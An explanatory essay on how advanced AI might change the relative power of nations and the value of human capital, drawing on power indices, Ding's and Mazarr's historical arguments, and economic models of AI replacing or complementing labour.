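# How advanced AI could shift relative national power and the role of human capital

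## How national power is measured and where human capital enters

National power is a state's capacity to get what it wants from other states. States have long drawn much of it from the number, health and skills of their people. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken or strengthen that link, since machines that do mental work may replace skilled people, make them more productive, or leave them out of practice. Countries also differ greatly in how many skilled people they have and how much AI they can run. Working out which countries would gain or lose power requires some international relations, where scholars have argued for decades over how to measure power, and some economics, where human capital has a fairly exact meaning.

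### Resources and outcomes

Analysts cannot observe national power directly, so they count resources, such as economic output, population and armed forces, and use them to estimate how likely a state is to get its way. In *National Power After AI*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Daniels and Chang (2021) return to a list by Hans Morgenthau, a founder of international relations as a discipline. Morgenthau named nine elements of power. Some are physical, such as geography, natural resources and industry. The rest are population, the readiness of the armed forces, national character, morale, and the quality of government and diplomacy. Like population, the last four are facts about people, and they are the hardest to count.

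A state's resources often fail to predict how it will fare. The British Empire should have won the American War of Independence on any tally of resources, but it lost. Tellis (2000), writing for the American research institute RAND, pointed to the Soviet Union and Iraq. Both ranked as fairly significant powers on some aggregate indicators, yet the Soviet Union collapsed from within and Iraq's forces proved ineffectual in war. Measuring resources is still useful. Tellis, in *Assessing National Power in Asia*, treats material power as necessary but not sufficient for a state to reach its strategic aims, which seems about right. An index of resources estimates what a state could bring to a contest, but the result also depends on what the contest is about and how well the state uses what it has.

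Power is also relative. If one country's economy grows by a fifth over ten years while its rival's doubles, both countries are richer, but the first country's economy is smaller relative to its rival's. Economists mostly care about the absolute gain because people live on it, but a state's position among other states depends on how it compares with them. A forecast that AI will raise a country's output by some percentage is therefore not enough to tell whether the country will gain power, because that also depends on what happens to its rivals.

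### Three measures of power

The simplest measure of national power is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces in a year. It is a fair guide to how much a government could tax, spend and build. But comparisons between countries depend on how one converts currencies. China's economy is larger than America's at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices, and smaller at market exchange rates.

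Scholars who study war have more often used the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which comes with Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* data set and covers 1816 to 2022. A state's score is the average of its shares of the world total for six components: total population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel output. Three of the six are headcounts, and none measures what the people can do. A state with a tenth of the world total on each headcount and nothing on the other three components would score 0.05. Correlates of War warns that the quality of the data varies greatly between states and years. It also corrected a typing error in one entry for military personnel, which lowered Russia's score for 2000 from 0.11 to 0.05.

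In *The Power of Nations*, the political scientist Michael Beckley objects to gross indicators of power because they leave out liabilities. A large population produces a lot, but it also consumes a lot, and what it consumes can't be used against rivals. In his book *Unrivaled*, he draws up a balance sheet for each country and subtracts liabilities from assets, according to the scholars' discussion in ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*. His index approximates this by multiplying GDP by GDP per person, with GDP per person as a proxy for how efficiently a country turns its resources into military strength.

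Two imaginary countries show how much the choice of measure matters.

| | Populous country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000 million | 100 million |
| GDP per person | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| GDP | $10 trillion | $6 trillion |
| GDP × GDP per person | 1 × 10¹⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |

The populous country is well ahead in GDP, but the rich one leads by more than three to one on Beckley's measure. The rankings differ because GDP is N × y for a country of N people producing y dollars each, while Beckley's score is N × y². Doubling the population at the same income doubles both figures, but doubling income per person doubles GDP and quadruples the Beckley score.

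Beckley's index squares national product, a choice that is open to question. Daniels and Chang recall that in 1938 Japan had about half the population and a tenth of the national product of the United States. Its Beckley score would have been roughly a fiftieth of the American one, yet it built a navy that could challenge America's in wartime. The score is consistent with Japan's eventual defeat but understates the scale of its challenge. *Economic capability 2035* (2026), part of the power index of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, still applies the formula to forecasts for 2035, though with a weight of only 0.83 per cent in the total.

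Suppose AI doubles the rich country's output without adding a single person. Its GDP rises to $12 trillion, past the populous country's, and its Beckley score quadruples to 14.4 × 10¹⁷, while the three headcounts in CINC stay the same. The measures would therefore disagree about a country that had automated its economy even more than they do today. Beckley's measure also uses income per person as a proxy for efficiency, which works as long as capable people and institutions generate the income. But once machines generate it, income per person could rise even if the country's people were learning less every year.

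### Human capital and its routes to power

Human capital is the knowledge, skills and health of a population, valued for what they let people produce. Economists call it capital because people build it up through schooling, training and medical care, and it then yields a return over many years. *Human Capital* (Karakulah, Lange and Naikal 2021), a chapter of a World Bank study of national wealth, estimates it as the present value of the labour force's future earnings. By this measure, it made up 64 per cent of total wealth in 2018 and was the largest asset in poor and rich countries alike. If AI came to do the same work for less money, wages would fall, and so would measured human capital, even if people's knowledge, skills and health were unchanged.

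Other indicators measure people's capacities more directly. The World Bank's Human Capital Index Plus estimates how much human capital today's newborns will build up, on average, by the end of their working lives, given the risks to health, education and employment in their country. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (Shin, 2026) turns the index into a weight for counting people. The published score S is logarithmic, with 325 as full potential, so a person's relative productivity is exp((S − 325)/100), and a country that scores 255 has about half the productivity per head that full health and schooling would allow. Shin multiplied population by this weight and by a further factor for a country's readiness to use AI. This moved 89 of 144 countries at least ten places from their rank by population alone, mostly because of the human-capital weight. However, the index describes the prospects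 of today's children, which may not closely match the skills of today's workers.

Skills and health reach national power by four routes, and AI need not affect them all in the same way.

The most familiar way human capital adds to national power is through production. Healthier and better educated workers produce more, and a government can tax that output to buy warships. The World Bank (2026) estimates that current deficits in health, education and skills at work cost low- and middle-income countries 51 per cent of future labour earnings.

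Population can also add to national power through invention, though this link is less straightforward. More people may mean more ideas, as an old argument holds, but ideas cross borders, and Shin notes that searches of post-war data have found no systematic relation between a country's size and its output per person. Skilled people seem to matter at least as much for adopting technology from elsewhere, as the economists Benhabib and Spiegel found when they compared growth across countries. Strategists still watch the number of people at the very top of the skill range. *Population, Power, and Security*, by Montoya, Atkinson and colleagues, reports that China's doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics rose from 7,766 in 2000 to 39,768 in 2018, while America's rose from 26,086 to 41,071. China, with over four times America's population, came to have nearly as many doctorates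 as America while its birth rate was falling, perhaps on purpose.

Armed forces need people who are fit enough to serve and skilled enough to use their equipment. Montoya and colleagues count poor youth health in the United States as a military weakness because it shrinks the pool of recruits. Military skill is also specific to the kind of war being fought. Daniels and Chang point out that an army that excels at high-intensity war may do badly against insurgents.

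The last way human capital contributes to national power is through competent government. Tellis argues that a state's capacity for rational strategic action and its relations with its own society determine whether it can turn material resources into power at all. States have often failed to do so. Daniels and Chang write that many European states declined to copy Napoleon's mass armies, even after his repeated victories, because such armies threatened the hierarchy inside their own forces. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) report the same point about AI from Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, who told them that its effect on the military depends mostly on how well the organisation absorbs it.

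### How an innovation changes the worth of what a state already has

Daniels and Chang think the larger effect of a major innovation is to change the value of assets that states acquired long before it arrived. Railways made the raw materials for steel more valuable to countries that happened to have them, and ballistic missiles made oceans much less protective, so countries could gain or lose power without any change in their own resources or geography. They think most talk of an AI race misses this effect because it assumes that AI makes each side's existing forces and firms somewhat better, so that whoever adopts it fastest wins.

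In their framework, an innovation can have three effects. It can introduce new elements of power, as the internal combustion engine did with oil and nuclear weapons did with uranium. It can change the importance of existing elements (their "coefficients", as if power were a weighted sum). It can also change states' intermediate goals. Before industrialisation, conquering land was a main way for a group to get richer, but afterwards raising productivity often worked better.

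AI adds new elements of national power, including data, AI specialists, organisations that have adapted to the technology, and compute, which is the hardware and running time used to train and operate AI. It also changes the value of existing elements. Population size will probably matter less, because machines will take over routine mental work and some fighting. Defence planners might come to count autonomous systems and domestic supplies of AI chips as they once counted soldiers and young adults. Productive scientists and engineers will probably matter more, because AI multiplies what they can do. AI could also change governments' goals, and one concern is that cheap automated surveillance will tempt more of them towards authoritarian rule. East Germany's secret police needed more than 1.5 per cent of the population as staff or informers, while automated surveillance requires far fewer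 people.

The paper presents these ideas as early thinking, and they rest on historical analogy. Still, the idea of shifting weights is useful because it separates a country's stock of skill from what that stock is worth in competition with other countries. It also reveals a weakness in the paper's forecast. In 2021, when the paper was written, it was possible to distinguish routine mental work, which AI would take over, from research, which it would assist. If AI can do the research too, the argument that it makes a large population less valuable also applies to a large corps of scientists.

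That line has since moved a long way. In December 2026, the strongest AI systems write and test software, reason through hard problems in mathematics and science, and work as agents, pursuing a goal over many steps with little supervision. They often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. They do not yet do everything a capable professional does.

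### Three rival claims

The boldest claim is that AI replaces human capital. The case for it is strongest if developers reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work people do. (Definitions vary; *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks.) People's skills would then count for little, and power would depend on who owned the machines. Some writers already measure power that way. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) assumes that a nation's power in agentic AI depends on its total computing capability, measured in zettaFLOPS (one zettaFLOPS is 10²¹ calculations a second). Pruet and colleagues propose tracking "National Inference Compute", the sustained rate at which a country can deliver AI output of a given quality. But they consider it an open question whether ten times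 the compute would produce decisively faster scientific discovery, and they say that nobody has yet found a way to use AI output at such scale to change the foundations of a nation's power.

An opposing claim is that AI raises the value of human capital. *AI and the Economy* (2026) treats skill with AI as a new form of human capital, as literacy and computer skills once were, and expects AI to reward people who already know enough to use it well. On this view, a country's advantage would come from educated people and from diffusion, the spread of a technology to other users, firms or countries. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union hope that using AI across an economy will matter as much as inventing it. CNAS gives this view some support, arguing that even a state with AGI would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable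 cost before gaining any power from it.

The remaining claim is that AI erodes human capital by reducing the stock of skill itself. The argument begins with cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool. People have long done this with writing and calculators, usually to their benefit. But offloading may also lead to deskilling, in which people lose a skill or never acquire it because they rely on a tool. The extreme case is cognitive dependence, in which a person or population can no longer do important mental work adequately without AI. A dependent country might look strong on every measure above while its AI kept running, but be badly exposed if a foreign supplier cut it off.

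These claims can be true of different tasks, or of the same task at different times. A radiologist's skill might gain value from AI for ten years while fading from disuse, and then lose its market value altogether. The mixture matters for relative power because replacement favours countries with compute, augmentation favours countries with schools and adaptable firms, and erosion hurts countries that rely most heavily on AI without keeping up the underlying skills. Strategists have given erosion the least attention. Pruet and colleagues call AI's effect on human cognition central to understanding the technology's implications, but place it outside the scope of their paper.

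## What earlier industrial revolutions did to the ranking of nations

Earlier industrial revolutions changed the ranking of the great powers. Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands during the first, from about 1780 to 1840, and the United States overtook Britain during the second, from about 1870 to 1914. Both countries had many people who could put new machines to use, so this history is relevant to whether AI will raise or lower the value of such people. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding and the RAND strategist Michael Mazarr have both cited it to argue that a country gains more power from absorbing a technology well than from inventing it.

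### Comparing a few countries in depth

Historians usually count about three industrial revolutions, which is far too few for statistics, so researchers rely on case studies. They pick a period of rapid technological change, choose the great powers that could plausibly have emerged as the leader, and look for what the winner had and its rivals lacked. A careful researcher also works out what each competing explanation predicts, such as the decade in which growth should speed up or the industries in which it should appear, and checks those predictions against the record. Most of the evidence comes from this step, because three outcomes alone prove little, but each comes with many dated facts that may fit one explanation better than another.

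Researchers who study only countries that rose may mistake any trait that ambitious countries share for a cause of success. Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) includes Japan's challenge to the United States between about 1960 and 2000, which did not lead to the expected economic power transition. Ding defines such a transition fairly narrowly, as one great power keeping its productivity growing faster than its rivals' for a sustained period. That is not the same as national power, though a country with a long lead in productivity can usually build a great deal of power.

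### Inventing industries or spreading technologies

Ding wants to replace the leading-sector account of how countries rise. In that account, a country invents and dominates a new industry that grows much faster than the rest of the economy, and its firms collect monopoly profits until foreigners catch up. The idea has greatly influenced governments. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz (2024) recalls that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake the United States through its dominance in consumer electronics and semiconductors. In *The Innovation Fallacy*, Ding (2024) finds similar thinking in a 2018 speech by Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, about the power of "disruptive technological innovation" to change history.

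Ding's own account is about general-purpose technologies, which change many industries and need complementary investments before they pay off. In an interview with the Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2024), he contrasts them with electric vehicles, which are important but have only one real use, transport, whereas electricity and AI can change work almost everywhere. A country gains from a general-purpose technology mainly by spreading it through its whole economy, even if the technology was invented elsewhere.

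Breadth could matter more than dominance of a new industry because it raises productivity across more of the economy. If one country doubles productivity in a new industry that makes up 4 per cent of its economy, its total output rises by about 4 per cent. If a rival uses a general-purpose technology to raise productivity by 20 per cent in industries that make up half of its economy, its output rises by about 10 per cent. The two accounts also differ on timing and on which people matter, so historical records can help to decide between them.

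| | Leading-sector account | Diffusion account |
|---|---|---|
| When the large gains come | Soon after the invention | Often decades later |
| Source of relative advantage | Control of a new industry | Wider and deeper adoption |
| Where growth appears | In a few new industries | In many industries, including old ones |
| People who matter most | Leading scientists and inventors | Large numbers of ordinary engineers |

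### Britain, America and Japan

Ding's account of the first industrial revolution puts more weight on the spread of iron machinery through many British trades than on cotton and steam, which get most of the credit in popular histories. British firms dominated cotton, which grew very quickly, but steam came too late to fit the leading-sector account. Although James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, steam power added little to British growth before about 1830.

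France was at least Britain's equal in science, and from 1794 the École Polytechnique gave its best engineers a mathematical training that Britain could not match. Britain's advantage was that it had many millwrights, mechanics and toolmakers who could build a machine from a description, adjust it and keep it running. Most of them learned through apprenticeships, and from the 1820s some also attended mechanics' institutes, which offered classes and libraries to working men.

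In the second industrial revolution, the United States overtook Britain in productivity despite being well behind in basic science. Germany had seemed more promising, because its universities led the world in chemistry and its chemical firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes by 1913. Ding attributes the American success to firms' use of specialised machine tools to make interchangeable parts, which workers could assemble without filing each piece to fit. The method started in firearms manufacture, then spread to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges also gave large numbers of mechanical engineers a practical training, and professional societies promoted common standards, which helped engineers carry methods from one industry to another.

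Electricity, the technology people most often compare with AI, came too late to explain America's rise. American factories got most of their gains from electric motors in the 1920s, after the United States had overtaken Britain. This supports Ding's claim that general-purpose technologies take a long time to raise productivity. A technology can therefore be enormously important without determining which country leads during the decades when people are most excited about it.

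The Japanese case is the hardest one for the leading-sector account. By the 1980s Japan excelled in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, so on that account it should have become the leading economy. But Japan was better at inventing things than at using them across its economy. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* summarises Ding's explanation, American employers brought computers into many more kinds of work, and could draw on a broad pool of software engineers and computer scientists to do it.

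Other explanations for Japan's failure to overtake the United States are at least as familiar. Its share and property markets collapsed in the early 1990s, its banks carried bad loans for years, and its working-age population began to shrink. None of these has much to do with how many programmers Japan trained. They do little to defend the leading-sector account, which predicted a Japanese lead that never arrived, but they make it hard to tell how much of the difference between the two countries came from computers.

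Besides the historical cases, Ding analyzes data from more recent decades, when countries that trained more software engineers tended to use computers more intensively. The larger sample makes coincidence less likely. But rich, well-governed countries tend to have both more engineers and more computers, so the correlation is weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of countries.

### Ordinary engineers as a national asset

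Britain and the United States had what Ding calls "skill infrastructure", the education and training systems that widen the pool of people with engineering skills relevant to a general-purpose technology. General schooling doesn't guarantee this form of human capital, because a country can have high literacy and few people who can fit a machine to a new use. Excellence at the highest levels of education doesn't guarantee it either. Germany would have ranked far above the United States in 1900 by number of doctorates, a measure strategists like to follow.

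Ordinary engineers matter in this theory because adopting a general-purpose technology takes many small adaptations. A brewery, a shipyard and a printing works can all use the same kind of engine, but someone has to work out how in each of them, and there are too many workplaces for a few brilliant inventors to do this alone. Standard training also lets engineers understand each other's solutions, so a method that works in one firm can spread to others.

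Ding applies the theory to AI and favours the United States for now, because it has more computer scientists and AI specialists spread through the economy. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told a US Senate committee that people overrate China when they judge it by its capacity to innovate. He argued that China was "far from being a science and technology superpower" when judged by its capacity to spread technology. American strategists have taken up the general point. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) recommends preparing for a "diffusion marathon" instead of a sprint to AGI, and CNAS (2025) argues that American models will not win the contest simply by beating Chinese ones on tests.

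People who accept the theory can still disagree about which country it favours. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) also treats large-scale deployment as the real source of power, and judges that China may already be years ahead because it has put AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Ding looks mainly at the skills and institutions that should produce adoption, while the Stimson Center looks at deployment and the industrial policy behind it. Figures on who uses AI today can settle part of this dispute, but not how much AI in a Chinese port should count towards national power compared with AI in an American law firm, and history offers no agreed way to compare the two.

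### Mazarr's broader argument about societies

In RAND's *A New Age of Nations* (2026), Mazarr extends the argument from engineers to society as a whole. He thinks that success with AI will be more a social challenge than a technological one, and that the leading countries will be those that use AI to make their societies more competitive. In an interview about the paper (RAND, 2026), he supports this by comparing Britain with France. French scientists advanced industrial technology about as far as British ones did, but Britain treated entrepreneurs better, had more private capital for them to borrow, and had networks of engineers who experimented with new devices.

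Ding also credits the engineers, while Mazarr adds the reforms that followed. Over some 50 to 75 years, Britain reformed child labour, working conditions, workers' rights, environmental protection and its political system. Mazarr attributes these changes to loose alliances of popular activists, members of the elite and well-known cultural figures. He thinks the reforms spared Britain the worst effects of industrialisation and helped it stay strong. This is harder to establish than the point about engineers, because Britain was already the leading industrial power when many of the reforms began. The reforms may have preserved its lead, or Britain may have had the means to make them because it was ahead.

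The framework behind the paper comes from a 15-month RAND study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, described in *The Sources of Societal Competitiveness* (Mazarr, 2022). The team reviewed histories of the rise and fall of nations, case studies of particular countries, and hundreds of empirical studies on narrower questions. It identified seven characteristics of competitive societies: national ambition and will, a unified national identity, shared opportunity, an active state, effective institutions, a learning and adapting society, and diversity combined with pluralism. It found that these characteristics work best in combination and that a country can have too much of any of them. AI could strengthen or weaken several of them.

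National ambition is the drive, in individuals as well as governments, to achieve things and to count for something in the world. Mazarr's example of AI strengthening it is the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a competitive model, which set off an outpouring of national pride in China. People might also gain confidence from seeing their firms become more productive and their children learn faster. But people who expect AI to take their jobs or take control of society may stop trying, and people who let AI do their thinking may lose the habit of effort. Mazarr calls both dangers cognitive offloading, which stretches the term, because losing heart is different from handing a task to a machine. Experiments can measure how offloading affects skill, but they are much less useful for judging whether a nation is losing its ambition.

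Shared opportunity means that people can use their talents whatever group they were born into. AI could widen it by giving a capable assistant to people who could never afford one. Mazarr imagines a citizen using a model to find the legal principles needed to fight a local government agency. AI could also narrow opportunity by removing the jobs that have helped people move up. For national power, the number of people who get to contribute matters most. A country that used AI to multiply the output of a small elite might look stronger on economic and military measures for some time, while most of its population contributed less and less.

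A learning and adapting society looks for new ideas and changes its institutions in response to them. AI can help by speeding up research and letting governments test policies more quickly. Mazarr would start with education, where he wants two to five years of varied experiments, with AI helping to analyse the results. But AI also threatens a society's ability to learn. Mazarr's 2022 study named the corruption of the information environment as a major risk to American learning before most people had used a chatbot. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) warns of "cognitive surrender", in which people who face a hard problem hand their judgement to AI. An institution where everyone does this can't learn much from its mistakes, because nobody in it has thought about the decisions.

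These possibilities make the outcome uncertain. Mazarr thinks it depends on choices that Americans have hardly begun to discuss, and that they have less time than Victorian reformers, who had decades. RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power* lists measures from his paper, including building AI competence in government, spreading AI skills through society, and supporting uses of AI that widen opportunity. These are reasonable proposals, but most would be reasonable even if his account of history were wrong.

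### How far a few cases can carry the argument

With so few cases, an explanation can fit by luck. Suppose a trait has an even chance of being present in any country, and a researcher expects to find it in three winners. Even if the trait had no influence, it would be present in all three one time in eight. If the researcher tries seven such traits, the chance that at least one fits all three cases is 1 − (7/8)⁷, or about 61 per cent. A match between a trait and a list of winners is therefore weak evidence on its own. Real case studies provide stronger evidence because researchers also trace how the trait produced the result.

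The winners also differed from their rivals in many other ways. Britain had cheap coal close to its industries, a powerful navy and a large overseas trade. The United States had abundant natural resources, a huge domestic market and a steady supply of immigrants, any of which might have encouraged firms to standardise their products. Causation could also run the other way, since a country with growing engineering firms has good reason to train engineers. Ding's evidence on timing helps with some of these problems, but three cases are too few to separate so many possible causes.

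Ding and Mazarr also make judgements that others could make differently. Ding must decide which inventions count as general-purpose technologies, and when each revolution began and ended. If he had treated electricity as the decisive technology of the second revolution and extended the period to 1930, his account of that revolution would change. Mazarr's categories are looser still. He admits that the learning society is abstract, and adds that "you kind of recognize it when you see it". Researchers who already know which countries succeeded may well recognise it more easily in those countries.

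The RAND study reports finding no country that rose to predominance and stayed dynamic for long without some form of national ambition. If the RAND team judged its cases correctly, ambition may be necessary, but that doesn't make it an advantage over rivals, because many losers had it too, including Napoleonic France and imperial Japan. The study argues that any of the seven characteristics becomes harmful in excess. This is sensible, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because any failed country can be said to have had too little ambition or too much. To its credit, the team presented its work as a way to start a debate. Ding's theory is easier to refute, because it names one kind of skill and predicts when and where growth should appear.

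His focus on productivity leaves out some ways that leading an industry can bring power. In the years before the First World War, German chemists learned to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air. The industry was a small part of the German economy, but it let Germany keep making explosives after the British navy cut off imports of Chilean nitrates. A country that controlled the best AI or the chips it depends on might have similar leverage over others, whatever happened to its average productivity.

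The qualities that bring success in one era don't necessarily bring it in the next. An earlier RAND paper led by Mazarr observes that Britain dominated the first phase of industrialisation but failed to keep up in the second, and treats such failures as normal. The United States won the last two of Ding's contests, which is some evidence that it adapts well, but there was similar evidence for Britain in the Victorian era.

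### Whether AI needs skilled people to spread it

A deeper objection is that AI may differ from every technology in the historical record. The American historian Hal Brands has edited a volume that, in Alnajar's description, is about whether AI will follow the script of steam, steel and the atom "or tear it up". Steam engines needed mechanics and computers needed programmers, so countries that trained many of them could adopt the technology faster. The problem for Ding's theory is that AI can supply some of this skill itself. The problem is serious in Japan's case, because Ding thinks Japan lacked software engineering skill, and AI agents can now do a good deal of that work. A country short of programmers could rent the equivalent from abroad. It might then need electricity, compute and a willing supplier more than it needed engineering colleges.

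Ding was still arguing for implementation over innovation in December 2025, on the podcast behind Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). His side can fairly answer the objection by pointing out that adoption has always involved more than writing software. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took decades. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, expects that AI may also take time to show its full economic effect, as electricity and the internet did. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to decide who signs off on its results and who is liable when it is wrong.

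Cotton mills also offer a precedent for machines that have much of the necessary skill built in. By 1910, mills around the world could buy much the same spinning machinery from Britain, and often hired British managers to run it. Yet the economic historian Gregory Clark, in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (1987), found that one mill worker in New England did as much work as nearly six in India, China or Japan. Clark looked for the cause in local working culture rather than training, so his finding fits Mazarr's account better than Ding's.

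Mazarr could go further and argue that AI will make social differences more important. If many countries can use equally good AI, their relative advantages will come from things they can't buy. This argument is strong if access is equal, but it fails if a few countries keep the best systems for themselves or are the only ones that can afford to run AI on a very large scale. Wide use also may not be an advantage in every setting. Daniels and Chang warn that adopting AI can bring new vulnerabilities and accidents, so a country also needs people who know enough to judge where not to use it.

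How long these replies hold depends on how much of the adaptation AI can do itself. As long as people run the organisations that adopt AI, their willingness and ability to change will limit how fast the benefits arrive. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, expect AI to become a "sorting mechanism" among nations, though perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts claim. But if AI can redesign a firm's work as well as write its software, and owners let it, the delay could be much shorter than it was for electricity.

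Even if the replies are right, the skills Ding counts may no longer be the ones that matter. Programmers were scarce in the computer age, but in the next few decades the scarce people may be managers who can reorganise a business, electricians who can wire a data centre, and doctors or officials who know enough to catch an AI's mistakes. America's lead in computer scientists would then be a poor guide to how well it will do. Countries with few software engineers offer a fairly direct test. If they start to use AI as widely and productively as countries with many, the skill infrastructure that Ding says decided the earlier contests will have lost much of its value.

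## Economic theory: the value of human capital when AI can do the work

Whether AI needs skilled people to spread it depends on whether the two are complements or substitutes in production. Economists call two inputs complements if more of one makes the other more useful, as more lorries do for drivers. Inputs are substitutes if one can do the other's job, as a freight train can do a lorry's. AI can be either, even within one profession. A program that drafts contracts takes work from junior lawyers but makes a senior lawyer who can spot a bad clause more productive.

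### Adding AI workers to a population

The limiting case is perfect substitution, in which AI can replace human labour in every task at a fixed rate of exchange. A country's effective labour is then a simple sum:

effective labour = (people × their productivity) + (AI workers × their productivity)

One AI worker-equivalent is enough AI to do the work of one average person. Suppose country P has 800 million workers and country Q has 170 million, all equally productive, so P's workforce is 4.7 times Q's. P then adds 1,000 million AI worker-equivalents and Q adds 3,000 million. P now has a total of 1,800 million and Q has 3,170 million, so the ratio of P to Q falls to 0.57. To catch up, Q needed only 630 million more AI worker-equivalents than P, the difference between their human workforces. If both countries then multiplied their AI by ten, the ratio would fall to 0.36, close to the one-to-three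 ratio of their AI alone. The ranking would depend mainly on compute and the capital to pay for it, and much less on which populations grow or shrink this century.

The result changes if people and AI are complements. Suppose each AI worker needs one person to direct it. P can use only 800 million of its AI workers and Q only 170 million, so P keeps its whole lead while 2,830 million of Q's AI workers go unused. An intermediate rule multiplies the number of people by the number of AI workers and takes the square root of the product, which makes each useful without letting either fully replace the other.

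| How people and AI combine | P (millions) | Q (millions) | P relative to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1,800 | 3,170 | 0.57 |
| Square root of the product | 894 | 714 | 1.25 |
| One person for each AI worker | 800 | 170 | 4.7 |

Each country has the same people and the same AI in every row. The rows differ in what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can swap one input for another. It is infinite for perfect substitutes, one for the square-root rule and zero for fixed pairs. When it is below one, a shortage of one input limits output however much there is of the other. RAND's model of two rival blocs assumes perfect substitution, the case that most favours whichever side has more compute.

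### Restrepo's model of work under AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out how an economy could move from today's imperfect substitution between AI and human labor to perfect substitution. He assumes that developers reach AGI, so that for every kind of work, including physical work done through machines, some finite amount of compute can replace a person. He also assumes that the stock of compute keeps growing without limit. Firms may still leave some work to people if automating it takes so much compute that human labor is cheaper.

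Within each kind of work, people and compute simply add up:

X = L + R/α

Here X is the amount of work done, L is the number of people doing it, R is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to match one person. Different kinds of work can still be complements, because an economy can't make up for a shortage of food by designing more clothes.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and its value rises without limit if it doesn't. His examples include producing food and energy, moving goods, advancing science and defending the country. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests the arts, hospitality, design and customer support as examples, and thinks his own field, academic economics, may be one too.

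In the long run, compute does all the bottleneck work. Suppose people made all the deliveries while compute did everything else. As compute grew, factories would produce more goods but the number of deliveries would stay the same, so the price of a delivery would rise until it was worth using compute for deliveries too. Restrepo doesn't expect comparative advantage to prevent this, though some people hope it will because even the weaker of two trading partners gains by specialising in what it does relatively well. He argues that people could still specialise, but that a partner as large as the AI economy would also produce the same things and set their price.

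Wages then depend on the cost of compute. If the compute needed to match a bookkeeper costs $20,000 a year, no firm has a reason to pay a bookkeeper more than that. The wage stays above zero because compute has other uses, and employing a bookkeeper frees some of it for them. People who can do several kinds of work earn the most in whichever takes the most compute to replace. Supplementary work that stays human pays less than the cost of the compute needed to do it, since otherwise firms would automate it too.

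Leaving supplementary work aside, total output becomes

Y = A × (R + C)

where R is now the whole stock of compute, C is the compute it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output from each unit of compute. Restrepo models a single economy, but applying his formula to several countries gives the same kind of sum that put Q ahead of P. Labour's share of income is C/(R + C), which tends to zero as R grows.

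Reaching that point could take a while. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lowest figure, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second, or 80,000 times the world's computing capacity. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, report that the compute devoted to frontier models doubles every six months. If total capacity grew that fast, it would close the gap in about eight years, but it may well grow more slowly. The brain's capacity is also only a rough guide to how much compute AI needs for the same work.

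Workers' share of income can shrink towards zero without their wages falling. Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because some of them could always withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. The proof assumes competitive markets, with compute and human skill as the only scarce inputs. It fails if demand from data centres raises land and energy prices so far that people in the zone can't afford them.

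How automation proceeds also matters, especially for countries that have invested heavily in particular professions. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and algorithms limit automation, each breakthrough suddenly automates a task. The last task left to people in a profession may pay very well until AI can do it.

Restrepo also extends the model to science. In standard growth models, new ideas come from people, so a shrinking population eventually slows technological progress. With AGI, the supply of ideas depends on compute instead, so population would lose its importance for invention as well as production. Output then grows at g × (1 + 1/β), where g is the growth rate of compute and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 20 per cent a year and β is 2, output grows by 30 per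 cent a year.

### Tasks that stay human

Restrepo's conclusions depend on AI being able to do every task that growth requires. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, show how much those conclusions can change if AI can't do every task, or takes a long time to get there. Their model treats tasks as weak links, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them, so even an infinite supply of most tasks leaves output limited by the rest.

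They work out what would happen if AI performed some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy and σ is the elasticity, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so infinitely good software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Mental work that someone could do remotely on a computer accounts for perhaps a third of GDP, and performing all of it infinitely well would raise output by less than a fifth. The second result is very sensitive to the elasticity of substitution between this work and the rest of the economy. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise by half, and at 0.75 it would more than triple.

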